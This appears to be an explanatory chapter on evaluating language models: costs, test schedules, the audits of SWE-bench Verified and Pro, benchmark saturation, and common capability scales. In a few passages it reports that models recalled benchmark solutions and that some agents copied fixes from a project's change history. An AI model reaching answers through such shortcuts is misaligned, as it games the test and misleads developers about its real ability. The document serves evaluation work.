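The testing schedule depends largely on cost. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard spent about $40,000 to test nine models on nine agent benchmarks, or roughly $4,400 per model. Running every benchmark eight times would raise that to about $36,000 per model. Lambert credits Florian Brand with an estimate of more than $100,000 for an in-depth run of a modern agent suite. The estimate has no breakdown, but it is plausible for harder tests with repeated attempts. At $100,000 per run, testing 20 checkpoints would cost $2 million.

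Question-and-answer tests are much easier to shrink. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, researchers cut the computing needed for one large suite by a factor of 100 to 200 and still got nearly the same ranking of models. Another group reduced MMLU from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%. Shortened tests like these are suitable for a first look at very different models, but an error that size is too large for comparing neighbouring checkpoints, which may differ by less.

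Agent benchmarks can be shrunk only by a factor of 2 to 3.5. The best method so far keeps the tasks that 30 to 70% of past attempts solved, since tasks that all models solve or all models fail don't help distinguish between models. Each remaining task is still long, and its result depends partly on chance.

Lowering the model's reasoning effort also saves money, but it changes what the team measures. Artificial Analysis found that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at low effort, at $0.98 per task, and 58 at maximum effort, at $10.04 per task. A checkpoint that beats another at low effort may not beat it at the setting users will choose.

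*olmo-eval* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), describes software that the institute built to reduce the effort of rerunning the same tests. A *task* defines the questions and the scoring, a *suite* groups related tasks, and a *harness* controls how the model runs. A team can therefore give a model the same questions with and without a search tool, and change nothing else. The software records every run and its settings in one format, which helps prevent unnoticed setup changes like the one that reversed the Norwegian rankings.

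By default, olmo-eval runs simple questions directly and starts an isolated container only for tests that need one, such as those that execute code the model writes. Harbor, a tool for testing agents, uses containers for everything, which Ai2 considers too heavy for daily development. olmo-eval also reports each score's standard error and the smallest difference the test can reliably detect, and it compares two checkpoints' answers question by question.

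A reasonable schedule for a small team tests many checkpoints cheaply and a few thoroughly:

| When | What to run | What the team learns |
|---|---|---|
| Every saved checkpoint | Small versions of tests that a program can grade, plus answer length and the number of unreadable answers | Whether training has gone badly wrong |
| Every comparison of two recipes | Full versions of the tests that the change should affect, with more answers per question | Whether the change helped |
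| End of each training stage | The whole development suite, the old pretraining tests, the internal tests and a session of hands-on use | Whether anything else got worse |
| A few release candidates | Full agent tests, blind comparisons by people and the held-out benchmarks | Which model to ship |

SmolLM3's team expected its suite to run faster than training. This is a sensible limit for the more frequent tests, because results from a slower suite would arrive after the team had committed to the next step.

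Leaving all agent tests until the end would repeat the mistake with RULER. A team building an agent can run about 20 tasks of medium difficulty after each stage. Each run would cost about $640 at the highest price reported for a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, which is $1,600 per run. A score on 20 tasks has a standard error of around 11 points, which is too large to detect a modest improvement, but the team can still notice that the model has stopped using its tools properly while there is time to fix it.

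## When should a benchmark be repaired or retired?

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had created, and advised other developers to stop too. Five months later, it withdrew its support for the replacement it had recommended. Scores on both benchmarks were still rising, so a team that looked only at scores would have had little reason to drop either.

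### How a SWE-bench task is made

The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, draws on 12 open-source Python projects. Users of these projects report a bug or missing feature in a written *issue*, and a programmer then submits a change to the code, usually with tests. Each SWE-bench task pairs an issue with the change that resolved it. The model receives the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own change.

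The grading program then runs two sets of tests that the model never sees. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the fault is gone. The other passes both before and after the original fix, so a failure there means the model has broken something else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

This is an easy way to collect realistic tasks, but the programmers wrote their tests to check their own fix and had no reason to allow for a different one. In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove the resulting faults. Three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

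### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026, progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. As OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains, the company wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were responsible. It took the 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found material flaws in 59.4%, or 82 problems:

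| Flaw | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| The tests require a particular implementation that the issue doesn't specify | 35.5% |
| The tests check functions that the issue doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other | 5.1% |

One flawed task comes from Pylint, a program that checks Python code. Its diagram tool ignored type hints, which declare what kind of value a variable holds, and the issue is a request to include them in the diagrams. The original fix added a helper function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name, but that name doesn't appear in the issue. A model that makes the diagrams correct with a differently named function still fails, because the test file can't load.

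A task from SymPy, a mathematics library, has the opposite problem, because its tests check more than the task asks for. A programmer had fixed three bugs in one function with a single change, but the task describes only one: the function leaves out the root $x=0$ when solving $x^n=a \bmod p$ if $a$ is divisible by $p$. Models often fixed this bug correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

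The 82 problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score 83.6%, so a score of 80.9% left little room for genuine improvement. The real number of faulty problems may be higher, because OpenAI chose problems that a model often failed, a method that finds tests that reject correct work but is likely to miss those that accept incorrect work.

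OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning mentioned that the parameter had appeared around version 4.1 of the software. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the six-month rise in the top score, so recall could have caused the rise, though this doesn't prove that it did.

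To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question models from three developers about each problem over 15 turns. GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced details of original fixes. Gemini reproduced the new line of code from only a problem's identification number, and Claude quoted a programmer's comment word for word. A judge model checked that GPT-5's questions didn't reveal too much. OpenAI published only examples, not the share of problems each model could recall, so the size of the effect on scores is unknown.

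Faulty tests increase the effect of contamination on scores. If the tests require a name that the issue omits, a model that reasons well will usually fail, while a model that remembers the original fix will pass. Scoring the known faulty tasks separately can therefore help a post-training team detect contamination. If most of a checkpoint's gain comes from those tasks, the team should search its new training data for the solutions.

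### The replacement had similar faults

OpenAI instead recommended SWE-bench Pro, a Scale AI benchmark with longer tasks. Under the same questioning, models had shown fewer and milder cases of recall on Pro, and none could recite a complete fix. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited Pro and retracted its recommendation on 8 July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

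OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken, and two separate reviews examined them:

| Review | Tasks judged broken | Share of all 731 |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents that could run the code, with a researcher making the final decision | 200 | 27.4% |
| Five software engineers for each task | 249 | 34.1% |

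The company's estimate of about 30% lies between the two. The reviews differed most over tests that check too little. Engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and agents in 4.1%. The agents were more cautious, so a team that uses them to screen its own tests should expect to miss some lenient ones. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so even the higher count may be too low.

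Some faults are tiny. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that in one task from the OpenLibrary project, the description specifies one space but the hidden test requires two.

An independent auditor had checked 100 randomly chosen problems from Pro and warned against it the day after OpenAI recommended it. The most common fault was that the tests were too lenient. One task asks for a way to register with an invitation and no email address, but both of its tests supply an email address, so the requested case is never tested. Another test requires a wrong answer. It checks whether 3 is absent from a list containing 5, 3.14159 and 4, and passes only if the program reports that 3 is present. The random sample usefully complements OpenAI's work, which began from tasks that already looked suspicious.

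The top score on Pro, 80.3%, is itself a sign that the benchmark is flawed. A model with that score passed about 587 tasks. If the agents' count is right, only 531 tasks are sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. By the engineers' count, it passed at least 105. Lenient tests could explain many of these passes, and lucky guesses or memorization could explain others.

Some models had also copied the right solution from a project's history of changes, so Artificial Analysis removed Pro from its index of coding agents in June, The Decoder reports. It replaced Pro with DeepSWE, a test from the company Datacurve. Although no model had changed, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex rose from 65 points to 76 on the index and overtook Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, which scored 73.

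OpenAI didn't name another replacement. It now wants experienced developers to write new problems specifically for evaluation. This should help, because a developer can then make the instructions and the tests agree from the start. Three expert reviews of each problem in SWE-bench Verified hadn't been enough to repair tests written for another purpose.

### How quickly benchmarks saturate

A sound benchmark can also become useless because models get better. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. The best score was about 5% when Tier 4 came out in July 2025. By September 2026, 14 months later, GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% on a revised version, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

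Artificial Analysis now lists 14 tests as legacy evaluations. They include MATH-500, MMLU-Pro and three of the nine public benchmarks in SmolLM3's suite (AIME 2025, GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench). At least four of the 14, including Terminal-Bench 2.1 and the original CritPt, have newer versions in the company's main index. Many of the 14 may still be suitable for testing a small model.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied saturation in 60 text benchmarks. It calls a benchmark saturated if the top models' scores are too close to tell apart and near the highest level the benchmark allows. If the scores are that close but not near the highest level, it calls the benchmark *stagnated*, because a better model might still score higher.

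They measure this with an index based on the best score $s_1$ and the fifth-best score $s_5$:

$$S=\exp\left[-\left(\frac{s_1-s_5}{\text{SE}}\right)^2\right],\qquad \text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1)+s_5(1-s_5)}{n^{0.5}}}.$$

The index is 1 when the five models are tied and approaches 0 as the gap grows relative to the standard error. It doesn't depend on how high the scores are, so five models tied at 30% also get an index of 1. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation (0.7 or more).

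That count depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error. The ordinary formula divides by the number of questions $n$, but they divide by its square root to keep a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the results. Suppose the top five models on a 500-question test range from 76% to 80%. With the square root, the test counts as if it had only 22 questions and its index is 0.90, compared with 0.10 if all 500 questions count. When they tried the ordinary formula, the order of the benchmarks barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category. The study is therefore better evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than about how many are saturated.

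The share of saturated benchmarks rose from 42.9% among those less than two years old to 54.5% among those more than five years old, although this trend alone wasn't statistically significant. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because a larger $n$ lowers the saturation index even if the scores stay the same.

### Does hiding a test make it last longer?

Akhtar and colleagues conclude that expert curation helps a benchmark resist saturation and that hiding the test data doesn't. The second finding is weak evidence against internal and held-out tests, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private and a comparison this small could easily miss a real benefit. About half of all the benchmarks were saturated, so even if privacy made no difference, there would be about a 7% chance that none of the four private ones were saturated.

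Private tests are also worth keeping for a more basic reason. The study examines whether a score can still separate the top models, but a developer also needs to know whether the score reflects ability rather than memorized answers. Keeping a test private makes it harder for models to learn the answers, as they did with SWE-bench Verified. A private test may still saturate as quickly as a public one because models keep improving, but its results may be more trustworthy until then. Artificial Analysis keeps five of the nine tests in its main index private. When it revised AA-Omniscience, it removed the 600 questions it had published.

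The evidence for expert curation is also limited. Expert-curated benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age, but the groups differed in age overall, and Akhtar and colleagues say only that expert design may help. Expert curation is still worth paying for, because a carefully written question is more likely to have a correct answer key.

### Choosing between repair and retirement

The right response depends on what has gone wrong:

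| What the team finds | What to do |
|---|---|
| The grader rejects correct work or accepts bad work | Correct the tests or remove the tasks, then rescore every model |
| Agents can look up the solution | Remove the access and rerun the affected models |
| The training data contains many of the answers | Retire the benchmark and use newer or private tasks |
| Good checkpoints are all near the maximum | Add a harder test and keep a small part of the old one to detect losses |
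| Scores are close together but low | Look for faulty tasks and noise before replacing anything |

Correcting a grader takes little work if the team has saved its models' answers, because it can rescore them without running the models again. Closing a shortcut takes more, because agents may behave differently without it and so need to be run again. Some graders address shortcuts by checking how the agent worked. On its coding test FrontierCode, Artificial Analysis gives zero to any attempt that a scanner flags for looking up the solution.

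A team that repairs a benchmark by examining only its own model's failures will favour that model. Suppose two models each solve 60 of 100 tasks, ten of which are faulty, and each passes a different two of the faulty tasks. The team checks everything that model A failed and removes the eight faulty tasks it finds. Model A now has 60 of 92, or 65.2%. Model B passed two of the removed tasks, so it has 58 of 92, or 63.0%. The repair has created a lead of more than two points between equal models. Auditing every task, or a random sample, avoids this.

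Removing the easy questions can also widen the gaps between scores without making it easier to tell models apart. Artificial Analysis made its hard version of CritPt by dropping 30 of the 70 problems, which seven frontier models had each solved in all five attempts. For those seven models, a gap of 4 points on the full set becomes a gap of 7 points on the remaining 40. But the noise grows by the same factor, so the larger gap is no more certain. The full set is also better for measuring weaker models, which may still fail some of the 30.

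### Keeping a continuous record

Replacing a test breaks the record of progress. For example, a graph that joined Claude Fable 5's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and the much harder version 3.0 would show a sharp drop, even though the model had not changed.

The most direct solution is to run old models on the new test. METR did this for 14 of 33 older models when it enlarged the set of tasks it uses to estimate a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Since 2024, the time horizon had doubled every 109 days on the old task set and every 89 days on the new one. METR thinks the new set probably has a slightly different mix of difficulty. Without the reruns, readers could have mistaken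 part of that change for faster progress.

A post-training team can prepare to replace a benchmark by keeping a few old checkpoints, from weak to strong, and the software needed to run them. It can then use the old and new tests together for a while. Suppose the last two releases scored 88 and 92 on the old test and score 31 and 40 on the new one. The new test ranks them in the same order and shows that the old one had little room left to measure the improvement. If the next release scores 46, the team should record a gain of six points on the new test without converting it into points on the old one. If the two tests rank the old checkpoints differently, they probably measure different skills, and the team should start a separate record for the new test.

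With many models and tests, researchers can fit a common scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, point out that a model that is bad at a task and one that is extremely bad at it both score 0%, so no single benchmark can track progress for long. Their method connects benchmarks through the models that have taken more than one. It gives every model $m$ a capability $C_m$ and every benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$, and chooses the values that best fit

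$$\text{score}_{m,b}\approx\sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Suppose both slopes are 1, the old test has a difficulty of 0 and the new one has a difficulty of 3. A model with a capability of 1 scores 73% on the old test and 12% on the new one. A later model scores 73% on the new test and never takes the old one. Its capability must be 4, so it is three units ahead, even though the two models' best-known scores are identical. The calculation works only if enough other models have taken both tests.

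Epoch AI uses this approach for its *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a later version with better-justified estimates of uncertainty. The index is convenient for tracking long-term trends, but like any combined score, it should be read alongside the individual benchmark scores.

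METR's time horizon is another kind of common scale, based on human working time, which applies to any task. But equal multiples of time aren't equal steps in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the AI systems. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

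The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026) varied how the analysis treats uncertain human times in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

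A common scale also has the limits of the tests it is built from. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons estimated from Epoch AI's index with OpenAI's and Google's figures for work inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because employees may delegate tasks that are vague or impossible. But a gap this large is a good reason not to treat a horizon estimated from benchmarks as the length of job a model can do at work.

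### Why measurement is getting harder

A benchmark's estimates become imprecise when it runs out of hard tasks, as METR's measurements show. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the task set was nearly saturated and had few very long tasks. METR had also often guessed how long those tasks would take a person instead of measuring it. Understanding AI quotes METR researcher David Rein as saying that "extremely noisy" was meant literally as a description of the measurements.

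Longer tasks would narrow the range, but they are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* notes that GPQA's cost of about $100,000 shocked many academics in 2024, and argues that useful benchmarks keep getting more expensive as models improve. Much of the cost comes from timing people on the tasks. For example, timing three experts on each of 50 tasks costs $600,000 if each expert spends 40 hours per task and is paid $100 an hour.

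Much valuable work also has no automatic test of success. METR's November report on AI research skills, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises the results. The exponential trend continued for some abilities, but models were weaker at work that needs judgement than at coding. They did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of these evaluations useful. Even so, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on this task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

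Those two ratings describe real progress that would be hard to plot on a graph, and Matt Putz, one of the report's contributors, expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish. Human graders may also change their standards as they get used to better work. A team can check for this by including some of last year's answers, unlabelled, in each new round of grading. If the old answers get lower marks than before, the graders have become stricter, and the team can account for that when comparing this year's model with last year's.
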